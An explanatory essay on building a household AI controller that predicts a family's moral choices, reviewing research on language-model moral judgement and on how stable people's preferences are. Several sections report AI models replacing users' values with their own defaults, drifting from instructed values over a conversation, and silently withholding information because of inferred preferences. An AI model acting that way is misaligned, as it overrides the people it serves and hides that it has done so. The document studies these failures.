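A household needs the model to predict what the family would decide from what the family has said. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) directly tests this kind of prediction with choices between kidney patients. The researchers gave language models 20 of a person's choices as examples and asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time when people had to pick a patient, and 76% when they could also say they were undecided.

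The examples therefore contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it well. Kidney profiles suit a fitted model because every patient has the same short list of features, but a remark about a feverish child doesn't come in that form. A designer could have a language model hold the conversation and turn the answers into features, then use a simpler model to make the predictions.

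Small details can change a person's judgement a lot. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, but −0.32 to someone who pays off debts before buying food for their children. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the two cases 3.70 and 3.81. A controller that reasoned this way could miss a detail that would change a family's mind.

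Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, examined such changes more systematically, with 22 models. They started with dilemmas in which one of the two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people and measured how much more often they chose to break the rule in each variation:

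| Variation | What changes in the description | Average shift among people |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | It spells out the benefit of breaking the rule | 8.3 percentage points |
| Emotional | It describes the victims' suffering vividly | 10.5 percentage points |
| Relational | It replaces a stranger with someone close, such as a family member | 12.2 percentage points |

Nearly all the models also became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. A 10-point shift changes a model's usual decision if its chance of breaking the rule rises from 45% to 55%, but not if it rises from 25% to 35%. Models that followed rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted by about as much as the others.

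The models respond to context, but often not in the same way as people. Most models shifted furthest when the description spelled out the consequences, the variation that had the smallest effect on people. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas also didn't show whether a model would shift where people did. GPT-4o-mini matched people's majority view, or their lack of one, in 13 of the 20 dilemmas. An older and smaller model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, matched it in only 7, but its shifts followed people's more closely in the consequentialist and emotional variations.

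The comparison is also limited for a household because Sauter and Schirmer combined everyone's answers and treated them as a single respondent's. As in the early research on splitting bias, such averages don't show how individuals changed, so a model could match them perfectly and still be wrong about a particular family.

Some of the models' shifts may also come from the wording rather than anything morally relevant. Sauter and Schirmer had no control condition with irrelevant changes to rule this out. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests of four models, telling a story from a different perspective reversed more than a fifth of the verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing an emotion reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgements, with smaller effects in more capable models.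 If a controller writes its own description of the family's dilemma, its choice of words could therefore affect its prediction.

Better information about context may help language models predict people's moral judgements. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a system that learns moral contexts from people's judgements and uses a language model to describe their features. Without this structure, language models choosing among three possible answers generally matched people's judgements only 44% to 46% of the time. But the judgements came from a group, so individuals could still disagree about which contexts matter.

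### Whose values prevail in a conversation

Even if a model starts with an accurate record of the family's values, it may not keep to them. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested this in *Model vs. User* (2026), using simulated ten-turn conversations about conflicts between two legitimate values. Five scenarios set personal independence against security, and five set concern for others against personal power. One language model played the user and another the assistant. The researchers tried three assistants, which they instructed or modified to favour one side. They tracked which value an assistant was expressing with a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates this from the model's internal activity.

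With no instructions about values, all three assistants leaned towards independence and concern for others. They usually moved towards the user's side when only the user was pushing. When the researchers steered the assistant one way and the user pushed the other, the side that matched the assistant's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. It made little difference whether that side was the user's or the one the researchers had steered the assistant towards.

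A family's stored preferences would probably reach the model as written instructions, and such instructions often lost their effect. In one set of conversations, the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to favour power, and the user also pushed for power. The model's replies favoured power for several turns, but by the seventh they expressed more concern for others than for power.

Instructions could also fade when they agreed with the model's leaning. The researchers told another model, Qwen3-14B, to favour independence while the user pushed for security. Its lead for independence on the probe fell from 2.10 in the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the second, and stayed in that range. Checking only the first reply would have made the instruction look effective.

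Liscio and colleagues also tried changing the assistants' internal activity directly. This often kept them to the intended direction better, but sometimes an assistant got stuck repeating itself. When they pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards security this way, the coherence of its replies fell from about 93 out of 100 to below 30.

Real users might be more persuasive or less consistent than a model playing a user. The probe was only moderately accurate, and the researchers didn't check its readings of the conversations against human judgements. The three assistants are far less capable than the leading models of 2026, which may follow instructions more reliably. A controller could start a new conversation for each dilemma to avoid gradual fading, but each conversation would still begin with the model's own leaning.

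### When the model's view replaces the user's

The main risk is that a model fills gaps in its information about a person with its own defaults, and the person can't tell where. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found very similar moral profiles in GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models. These profiles roughly match the morality prevalent in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, though the models' answers changed with the phrasing of the dilemma. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) warns that when users leave details open, models' guesses may lean towards majority tastes, making their output more alike in those details.

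Overall accuracy can hide this. Suppose a family agrees with the model's default in 85 of 100 dilemmas. A model that always gave the default answer would be right 85% of the time. A model that made some use of the family's preferences might get 3 of the 15 unusual dilemmas right and 2 of the other 85 wrong, for an accuracy of 86%. It would still overrule the family in 12 of the 15 dilemmas where their values differ from the default. A designer should therefore report the accuracy for those 15 separately.

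The family probably wouldn't get a warning either. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) calls it *epistemic overreach* when a model bases a response on an assumed preference without flagging the assumption. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studied a similar problem in research agents, programs that search for information and write reports. When a request left out key information, the agents most often didn't notice. When they did, they usually made an assumption and carried on instead of asking.

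Storing preferences can make the problem last. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models with users who mentioned during an unrelated chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. Three models always recorded this in their notes, and the other two did so in 99% and 78% of cases. One note added an instruction to avoid making tasks "feel overwhelming", and later answers left out critical information without saying so. A stored preference for short answers also led models to pick an option for the user without explaining the trade-off. Two models saved a preference from a line on a web page as if the user had stated it. Similarly, if a family once called its energy bill stressful, the controller might stop mentioning what heating costs.

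A simple precaution is to store the family's exact words separately from the model's inferences. The model could also state its assumptions each time so that the family can correct them, although this may not be enough. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* found that in three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't detected anything missing. This may be because the agents detected only the more serious gaps.

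*From Weights to Words* (2026) presents a more systematic check, in an experiment on moral dilemmas with 450 people. A program infers what matters to a person, describes its top three inferences in ordinary language, and lets the person confirm or remove each one. The participants also rated predictions for dilemmas on which two versions of the preference model disagreed. This is a sensible test, because both versions would do well on easy dilemmas. But people can correct only the inferences they see. If the program has assumed that a neighbour's comfort matters less than the family's own, and this isn't among the top three, the person can't remove it.

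A controller could look for hidden defaults by predicting each decision twice, once with the family's answers and once without them, much as Li and colleagues did to measure GATE's benefit. If the predictions are the same, the answers made no difference. The family may agree with the default, but the controller has good reason to ask them before a decision with serious consequences. Even if the predictions differ, the model may still have misunderstood the answers.

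## Whether people give the same answer to the same question

A heating controller that chooses warmth over cost on Thursday because the family did so in the same dilemma on Monday may be wrong, since the family might have chosen differently on Thursday. Better boundaries between contexts, better weights on the objectives or a better conversation with the family can't remove this error. The stored answer is one of the family's answers, so we shouldn't expect it to match their next answer more often than the family's answers match each other.

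### Kidney choices over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this error by repeatedly giving people the same choices between kidney patients. Participants completed up to ten sessions in two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of those pairs appeared in every session, with only the order of presentation changed. Some of the six were controversial, and others had an answer that almost everyone accepted. The research comprised two small studies. Study One used simple cases, and Study Two used more complicated ones.

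In Study Two, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on uncontroversial pairs, but only 86 to 88% of the time on controversial ones. Across both studies, participants gave their usual answer to a controversial pair about 82 to 90% of the time.

These figures slightly overstate how consistent people are, because a person's usual answer is whichever one they gave more often. Someone who answered by tossing a coin in all ten sessions would rarely give each answer exactly five times, so they would score about 62% on average. A score of 86% is a little under two-thirds of the way from 62% to 100%.

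People changed their answers more often when the choice was close for them. The researchers measured closeness by fitting Bradley–Terry weights to each person's choices and using them to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores. Careless haste doesn't fit the data as an explanation, because rushing did not predict instability and unstable answers took longer than stable ones.

Part of this link may come from the method. People who answer erratically get small weights overall, which makes the options in all their pairs look closely matched. But that can't explain why the same people were almost perfectly consistent on the uncontroversial pairs.

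### How often one answer matches the next

The 86% describes how often a person gives their usual answer. A controller that has asked only once doesn't know whether it got the usual answer or the unusual one. Two answers match if both are usual or both are unusual, so if each answer is independent of the others:

chance of a match = (0.86 × 0.86) + (0.14 × 0.14) ≈ 0.76

About one time in four, a reused answer would therefore differ from the one the person would give if asked the same question again. If the controller used the person's usual answer instead, it would match 86% of the time, but identifying that answer would require asking more than once.

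| How often the person gives their usual answer | How often one stored answer matches the next |
|---|---|
| 99% | 98% |
| 86% | 76% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |

The 76% applies to one person whose score is 86%. In a group with that average score, people repeat their answers more often if their scores differ. Suppose half of them always give the same answer and the other half give their usual answer 72% of the time. The average score is still 86%, but the first half repeat their answers every time and the second half about 60% of the time, or 80% overall. Scores in the kidney studies varied by about that much: Boerstler and colleagues report a spread of 14 to 15 percentage points around the average.

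A designer should therefore judge a context against how consistently people repeat their own answers. Suppose the family agrees with its controller's stored choices in 70 of 100 new dilemmas, but gives the same answer only 76 times out of 100 when the questions are identical. About 24 of the 30 mismatches would then be expected even if the context's boundaries were perfect. Without repeating some of the original questions, the designer could mistake those mismatches for signs of a poorly drawn context.

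### Whether the whole pattern of choices holds steady

A person could change their answers on a few hard cases and still follow the same general rule. To check this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session's answers. They used *random forests*, which predict by a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. They then used each model to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients and counted how often two models made the same prediction.

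| Random forests trained on | Agreement in Study Two |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 79.6% |
| Sessions of different people | 73.4% |
| Sets of answers from one perfectly consistent rule | 88.6% |

Agreement between sessions is 79.6%, but about 11 of the roughly 20 percentage points of disagreement come from the method rather than from people changing their minds. The 60 answers used to train a random forest cover only a tiny part of the possible pairs, and the forest has to predict the rest. Two forests trained on different cases will make different predictions even if the person's rule never changes. The bottom row measures this effect using a perfectly consistent rule. The method doesn't account for the remaining 9 points or so.

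Even strangers agree on most pairs. For example, nearly everyone prefers a patient who would gain many more years of life if all else is equal. Agreement between two sessions of the same person is only about 40% of the way from the figure for strangers (73.4%) to the figure for perfect consistency (88.6%).

This result is discouraging for anyone who wants to collect a person's answers in one session and use them for a year, but it may exaggerate the problem. When a person answers close calls inconsistently, the forests differ even if the person's weights stay the same. A complicated rule is also harder to learn from 60 answers than a simple one, so even a perfectly consistent person may not reach 88.6% if they consider many features.

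### A larger group of participants

For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more people. They planned five sessions of 60 pairs, about two days apart, and showed six of the pairs twice in every session. Of the 1,227 people who passed all the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who dropped out, so the results may understate how often most people change their answers.

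Each patient had eight features, and the researchers varied the number of trade-offs in the repeated pairs. In the easiest pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. People departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, and significantly more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Because the researchers set the number of trade-offs in advance, this result is clearer evidence that hard cases cause instability than the fitted weights are.

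People who considered more features also gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer, though to a modest degree. Keswani and colleagues then fitted a model to each session and sorted participants by how stable their answers and models were. The two largest groups were the 147 people above the median on both measures and the 153 below it on both.

The steadier people relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. The less steady group kept using many features, and the weight they gave each one changed noticeably from session to session. This group also answered faster than people whose answers changed but whose models stayed stable, so haste may explain some of its instability, though it doesn't explain instability in general.

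Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. For the least steady group, models trained on one session also usually became less accurate as the person answered more questions in later sessions. Stored weights can therefore go out of date within two weeks, just as stored answers can.

### Sacrificial dilemmas and general surveys

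Kidney allocation is unfamiliar to most people, and they might answer other moral questions more consistently. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested this with six *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of another. In one dilemma, pushing a switch diverts poisonous gas from a room with five workers into a room with a single worker. Participants rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and rated it again 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make participants less likely to remember the stories.

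The average correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that everyone's ratings kept the same relative positions. About half of the 288 participants changed their rating of any given dilemma. An average of 14% switched sides on each dilemma, ranging from 20% for the one about poisonous gas to 8% for the one about a surgeon who could kill one patient to transplant the organs into five others. Across all six dilemmas, 46% of participants never switched sides.

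The available comparisons suggest that answers to these dilemmas are not unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas deliberately set one strong moral concern against another. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list retest correlations between 0.44 and 0.82 for other measures of moral judgement, including questionnaires about general principles. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared dilemmas with two such questionnaires and found them about equally stable. So asking the family for its principles instead of its decisions probably wouldn't avoid the instability.

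People also give inconsistent answers to questions outside ethics. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people. When they repeated 17 tasks, mostly psychological experiments, their second answers matched their first with an average accuracy of about 82%, counting close numerical answers as partly accurate.

That kind of figure includes answers that almost everyone gives, which reveal little about the individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyzes 49 items from the same dataset more strictly, subtracting the average answer to each item before comparing the two answers each person gave about four weeks apart. The remaining correlation was 0.61. Under the paper's statistical model, this means that 61% of the variation in how people differed from the average was stable.

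This stricter figure is the relevant one for a household controller, which could use the average answer without asking the family anything. The near-perfect stability on uncontroversial kidney pairs is similarly unhelpful, because people's own answers matter most where they disagree with others, and they repeat those answers less reliably.

### Slips, near-ties and changes of mind

How a controller should handle unstable answers depends on why they change. One cause may be *noise*, where the family has a settled preference but sometimes fails to express it because someone is tired or misreads a number. If the family's usual answer is its true preference and it gives that answer 86% of the time, Monday's stored answer and a new answer on Thursday each have an 86% chance of being right. Asking again every time is therefore no more accurate than reusing Monday's answer. Asking three times and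 storing the majority answer raises the chance to about 95% if the mistakes are independent. Asking three times in one evening would help less than asking in three different weeks, because the same tiredness could affect all three answers.

The third round of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, with 241 people's answers analysed, provides decent evidence of noise. People who had switched sides between the first two rounds were more likely than others to switch again, which returned them to their original side. Lasting changes of mind would have made them less likely to switch again. The researchers also suggest that some of the instability is measurement error, perhaps because people don't take invented dilemmas seriously enough to answer as they would in real life.

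Most of the inconsistency must come from changes in how people weigh the options, rather than from slips such as clicking the wrong button. Slips should be as common in easy cases as in hard ones, yet participants in Study Two of the kidney research departed from their usual answer less than 1% of the time on uncontroversial pairs. Small changes in weighing would fit this pattern, because they change the answer only when the options are already close.

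Another explanation is *indifference*. The kidney studies made people choose a patient, so participants who had no preference between the two would have had to pick one anyway, and might pick differently next time. If the family is indifferent, either answer is acceptable on any one night, and asking again wastes its time. But the stored answer is poor evidence of the family's weights, because it makes a near-tie look like a clear preference. Acting on that answer repeatedly can also do harm that no single decision reveals. A family that is indifferent each night between warming its own house and leaving power for the neighbours may still object if the controller favours the family's house every night for a year.

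Indifference explains the changed answers in the sacrificial dilemmas less well. Participants could choose a midpoint labelled "neither", but only about 11% of ratings moved onto it or away from it. People who switched sides moved by an average of 3.56 points, more than half the scale. Someone who was nearly indifferent should move from 3 to 5, not from 2 to 6. These people may have felt strongly pulled both ways, with a different consideration on their minds each week. The longer response times in the kidney studies would also fit this explanation. Someone who is torn may care a great deal about the outcome, so the controller shouldn't treat the choice as harmless. Making one option slightly better should settle the choice for someone who is indifferent, but not for someone who is seriously torn.

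People may also answer without having any view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, call such answers *non-attitudes*. The term comes from a 1964 study in which many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same policy questions months apart. They recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less influence, and treat inconsistent answers to repeated questions as the main sign of one. A household controller should be slower to discard inconsistent answers, because people with definite weights will also waver when two options score almost the same. A better sign of a non-attitude would be wavering even when one option is much better by the family's own weights.

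Consistent answers can also mislead. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who misunderstand a term the same way each time will give the same answers whenever they are retested. If the family always reads "equity" as equal bills but the designer meant equal comfort, the controller will learn the wrong preference.

The remaining explanation is that the family has really changed its mind. Monday's answer is then out of date, and the controller should replace it, even if it was reliable at the time. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, 16% of participants said they had changed their minds about at least one dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these people accounted for only about 19% of the switches. People don't always know why their judgements change, but tests of open-mindedness and reflective thinking also didn't clearly predict who would switch. Reasoned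 changes of mind therefore seem to explain a minority of the instability over a few weeks.

The steadier participants in Keswani and colleagues' experiment might be an exception, since their answers showed a trend toward relying on one feature. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, in which case a controller should follow their later answers. Or they may have got tired and started ignoring the other features, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. This second possibility is a reason not to always trust the latest answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish the two possibilities and that researchers also need people's reasons.

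All these experiments were also short, and none was designed to include life events such as having a baby or losing a job between sessions. A household controller might run for ten years. Real changes should become more common over that time, but slips and near-ties need not. A controller that discusses dilemmas with the family could also cause some of the changes. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a useful design for studying this. Participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, some discussed the dilemmas with a language model a week later, and everyone answered again two weeks after that. The last round lets researchers distinguish a lasting change from one that fades after the conversation.

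Fortunately, the controller doesn't always need to know the cause. Suppose the family chose warmth on Monday, and the controller asks the same question on three later evenings and gets "cost" each time. If a family with a settled preference gives its usual answer 86% of the time, these are the chances of getting that sequence:

| What is going on | Chance of warmth, then cost three times |
|---|---|
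| The family prefers warmth and slipped three times | 0.2% |
| The family always preferred cost, and Monday was the slip | 9% |
| The family is indifferent | 6% |
| The family preferred warmth on Monday and has since changed its mind | 55% |

The sequence fits a change of mind best, but it doesn't prove one, because lasting changes may be much rarer than slips or near-ties. The controller should still switch to saving money. That is the right choice if the family changed its mind or if Monday was the slip, and it does little harm if the family is indifferent. It would be a mistake only if the family had slipped three times in a row.

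## Whether preferences from one situation predict choices in another

A household controller rarely faces exactly the same dilemma twice. The amounts of power and the neighbours' circumstances vary, and sometimes there is a plan the family has never considered. Whether the family's earlier answer still helps depends on what has changed. Researchers have studied several kinds of change, from new quantities in a familiar dilemma to a move from imagined choices to real ones.

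### The same dilemma with different numbers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022), Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. It can fight the enemy's army, which kills soldiers on both sides, or bomb the enemy's civilians so that the enemy surrenders sooner. In one version, six million soldiers die if the country bombs no civilians, and killing four million civilians saves all the soldiers. Participants could also choose an option in between, such as killing two million civilians to save three million soldiers.

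Each participant judged 21 versions with different numbers. Between two and seven million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers.

The researchers then looked for contradictions. Suppose someone kills all four million civilians in the version above, where each death saves one and a half soldiers. In another version, killing two million civilians would save six million soldiers, or three per death, but the same person bombs nobody. We can write each outcome as (millions of civilians spared, millions of soldiers saved). In the first version, the person chose (0, 6) over (2, 3), which is clearly better than (2, 0). In the second, the person chose (2, 0) over (0, 6). No fixed ranking of outcomes allows both choices. Economists call the rule against such contradictions, including those that appear only through a chain of several choices, the *generalized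 axiom of revealed preference*.

In the baseline story, where the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, 71% of participants never contradicted themselves. Random answers produced a median of 61 contradictions. Simulated people who responded to the numbers as participants did on average, but made each choice independently, had a median of 45. Consistency was easy for the 367 participants who always picked the same extreme. But most participants compromised at least once, and 59% of those who compromised in the baseline story had no contradictions.

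This result led to a dispute over Joshua Greene's *dual-process model*, which explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional reaction against doing harm and a deliberate calculation of consequences. Guzmán and colleagues argued that such a conflict can't produce consistent compromises. Greene answered that his model allows for compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues responded that he had not explained the consistency. A controller can reuse consistent preferences regardless of which side is right.

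The study is good evidence that one set of preferences can cover many different quantities. But a session took about 15 minutes, so the study doesn't show that the same preferences would hold a week later. Consistent choices also aren't necessarily predictable, because many different rankings can fit the same 21 choices. The paper doesn't report fitting a person's weights to some versions and using them to predict that person's choices in the rest.

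Each participant also judged the 21 versions a second time with one fact changed. For some, the civilians had supported the war. For others, the soldiers had volunteered. The numbers were the same as before, but 78% of participants changed some of their judgements. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers, which with one parameter rounded to 2 becomes:

rightness = √(weight on civilians × civilians spared) + √(weight on soldiers × soldiers saved)

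The two weights add up to 1. Because of the square roots, each further life on one side adds less than the last, so the formula favours compromises. The weight on civilians was 0.61 in the baseline story, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. These weights imply roughly the following shares of soldiers saved:

| Story | Each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers | Each civilian death saves 3 soldiers |
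|---|---|---|
| Civilians supported the war | 61% | 76% |
| Neither group was willing | 49% | 66% |
| Soldiers volunteered | 27% | 43% |

A program that had learned the baseline weight could still predict choices when the number of soldiers changed from 1.5 to 3. But if the soldiers were volunteers, it would save 49% of them where the average participant would save 27%. A household controller could make the same mistake if it learned a family's preferences on nights when the neighbours' battery had failed, then applied them on a night when the neighbours had sold their stored power for a profit. The shortage would be just as large, but the family might feel less obliged to share.

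The direction of these changes was easier to predict than their size. Participants mostly shifted harm towards people who had consented to the war and away from people who hadn't, and 69% never moved it the other way. A designer might therefore know that the family will give less to neighbours who sold their power, but still have to ask how much less. As in the debate over holism, the designer could keep the weights fixed by treating a self-inflicted shortage as a separate feature, but only if the designer already knows that blame matters to this family.

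### When earlier decisions change the next one

The history of a dilemma can also matter. In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues asked 33 online workers to imagine an epidemic with a scarce cure. In each of 20 questions, participants compared two plans for which group should get the cure in each phase. The six groups were the elderly, the medically vulnerable, caregivers, people who had followed public-health advice, military personnel and essential workers. Participants saw how many people in each group would be cured, die or remain at risk, and explained every choice.

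The researchers assumed that curing more of a group stops adding value once enough of its members have the cure:

total score = sum over groups of (weight × the smaller of the share cured and the group's threshold)

Suppose someone gives caregivers a weight of 2 and a threshold of 30%, and gives the elderly a weight of 1 and a threshold of 80%. At the start, curing another 10% of caregivers adds 0.2 to the score, and curing another 10% of the elderly adds 0.1, so caregivers go first. Once 30% of caregivers have the cure, curing more of them adds nothing, and the elderly take priority. The person's priority changes with the state of the epidemic, even though their weights and thresholds stay the same.

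On average, participants gave caregivers priority while few people had the cure, and later gave more weight to the elderly and people who had followed public-health advice. Chen and colleagues conclude that moral preferences depend on past allocations and expected effects, but acknowledge that their sample is too small to establish statistical significance.

Part of this result also follows from the formula itself. With positive weights, a group's priority can only stay the same or fall as more of its members are cured, so the flattening curves the researchers report were guaranteed. A fairer test would have been to check whether the thresholds predicted new choices better than fixed weights alone. The written explanations, which don't depend on the formula, give the result some support. One participant justified a choice by noting that many elderly and vulnerable people had already received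 the cure.

Better evidence comes from *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, which used real electric shocks. Participants could let two people receive a painful shock or shock a third person instead. All three were working with the experimenters. Each participant faced the choice twice, and about a third chose differently the second time, mostly to spread the harm fairly.

These participants could have changed their answers without changing their preferences. Suppose a participant shocks the third person in the first round and lets the other two receive the shock in the second. Everyone has then had one shock. Repeating the first answer would have meant two shocks in total instead of three, but the same person would have received both. A participant who cares about fairness over the whole session therefore has good reason to switch, but would seem inconsistent to anyone who recorded only the two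 answers.

This is a problem for any controller that stores an action and repeats it. The family may have agreed to let the neighbours go short once because it was the neighbours' turn. A controller could record who went short on earlier nights and score fairness over the week instead of the hour. Asking the family the original question again, without mentioning what happened last time, would not reveal the problem.

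### One dilemma after another

Judging one dilemma can also change how people judge the next. Psychologists call this a *transfer effect*, which is a confusing name here because the effect isn't evidence that someone's preferences carry over.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, studied this with two trolley cases. In *Switch*, a bystander can redirect a runaway train away from three people and onto a track where it will kill one. In *Push*, the only way to save the three is to throw a heavy person off a bridge into the train's path. Participants rated whether the bystander should act, from 1 ("certainly no") to 6 ("certainly yes"). The researchers analysed the answers of 172 people, each of whom judged both cases in one of the two orders:

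| Dilemma | Average rating when judged first | Average rating when judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | 2.40 | 2.45 |

Judging Push first lowered the average rating of Switch from clear approval to almost exactly the middle of the scale, but judging Switch first did not significantly change ratings of Push. If people were just trying to be consistent, each case should have affected the other.

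Wiegmann and Waldmann explain the difference by how each action causes its results. In Switch, the one person's death is a side effect, so people can focus on either the rescue or the killing. Considering Push first draws their attention to the killing, and they then notice it in Switch too. In Push, the death is the means of the rescue, so people can't think through how the action saves three people without thinking about the death of the fourth. Considering Switch first therefore can't make them see Push as simply a rescue.

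Several further tests supported this explanation. The researchers wrote a case in which the bystander pushes three people off the track, and the train then kills someone further along. Participants approved of this, and they rated it about the same whether they judged it before or after Push, even though the two cases look very similar. Judging the new case before Switch raised the average rating for Switch from 4.28 to 4.69, but the increase was only marginally significant.

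Another experiment used stories about a burning house, a shark and poisonous gas. In one shark story, a bystander makes a noise that sends the shark towards a different swimmer. In the other, the bystander shoots a man on the pier so that he falls in and the shark eats him. Across all three settings, ratings for actions with a fatal side effect, such as making the noise, fell from 3.87 to 3.33 after a case that used someone's death as a means, such as the shooting. Ratings for the second kind of case barely changed. The pattern was similar when the two stories came from different settings, so reading about the shark could affect how someone then rated an action in the burning house.

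The researchers also checked whether ratings of Switch shift more easily only because they are less extreme. They raised the number of people saved from 3 to 1,000, which moved ratings of Push towards the middle of the scale and ratings of Switch towards approval, but the order of the two cases still affected only the ratings of Switch. The explanation remains contested. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* mentions a rival theory from Horne, Powell and Spino, in which people treat the first case as evidence and revise their beliefs more readily in one direction than in the other.

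If a controller asks the family about a harsh plan and then a milder one, the second answer may partly depend on the order. The family might have approved of the milder plan on any other evening. The controller should therefore avoid storing answers from a long run of questions as though they were independent.

Order effects also complicate research on whether preferences carry over. If an experimenter asks about two dilemmas in one sitting and the first answers predict the second, answering the first question may have caused some of that agreement. Asking about the two dilemmas on different days, in random order, would reduce the problem.

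### Adding an option

People's answers can also depend on the options they are given. In the *Moral Machine*, an online experiment, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The researchers concluded that people wanted cars to favour the young over the old and women over men, among other preferences. But participants always had to choose one group or the other.

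Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions about how to program such cars. One randomly assigned group had to choose, for example, whether the car should save men or women. The other group could also answer that the car should treat them equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

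A program that learned from the first group would give gender far too much weight. In a Bradley–Terry model of the pooled answers, being a woman would add ln(0.877 ÷ 0.123) ≈ 1.96 to the log-odds of being saved, even though almost everyone would rather the car ignored gender. When people must choose between two options that differ in only one respect, even a tie-breaker they hardly care about can look like a strong preference.

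The Moral Machine's researchers reasonably objected that the two unequal options mentioned killing and "treat equally" didn't. They suggested that it would have been equally accurate to say the car kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this in a second study of 843 people, where the third option was for the car to decide who lives and who dies without considering personal features. Equal treatment remained the most popular answer for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to save people who were obeying the law over people who were breaking it. The wording clearly mattered, although it can't account for most of the gap on gender.

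In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues also published data from users who had finished the Moral Machine's dilemmas and then adjusted nine sliders to show what should matter, with the middle of each slider meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common position was equality for gender and fitness, but not for age, the number of lives, or whether a pedestrian was crossing legally. The sliders clearly conflicted with the earlier choices only on social status, where users had tended to save people of higher status in the dilemmas but mostly chose equality on the slider.

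The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have pulled the final answers towards those choices. That makes the disagreement on status more convincing and the agreement on age less so. Bigman and Gray found that about 80% of people wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, so the two methods still give opposite impressions of what most people think about age.

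A family's forced choice between two plans gives a household controller reasonable evidence of which plan the family prefers, but weak evidence of why. If the family has only ever chosen between heating its own house fully and giving all the power away, the controller can't assume the family would reject an even split. When a new kind of option appears, the controller should show it to the family. When the controller asks which features should matter, it should let people answer that a feature shouldn't count at all.

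### From imagined choices to real ones

Most studies of moral preferences ask people to imagine a situation. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) first gave 208 people hypothetical trolley problems. In the laboratory, some then had to choose whether to let five mice receive an electric shock or press a button to divert it to a single mouse. These participants believed the choice was real, but the shock was fake. The other participants only imagined the same choice.

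People's answers to the trolley problems did not predict whether they pressed the real button. People were also more likely to divert the shock when they thought the mice were real than when they were imagining them. However, the British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* reports that, among people who pressed the real button, those who had favoured saving the greater number in the hypothetical dilemmas did so faster and with less doubt.

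*Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* (Colman, Gold and Pulford) points out that the experiment changed the victims from people to mice and the harm from death to a shock. Someone might refuse to kill one person to save five but be willing to shock one mouse to spare five. That person's answers could differ because the moral questions are different, not because one situation was imaginary.

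The results from the group that only imagined the mice help answer this objection. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* reports that people who preferred to judge actions by their outcomes were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined version. Their preference therefore carried over from people to mice, and it stopped predicting choices only when the mice seemed real. But failing to find a link doesn't prove that there is none, particularly when each person made just one real decision. If most people press the button, there are also few refusals to predict, which makes a link harder to detect.

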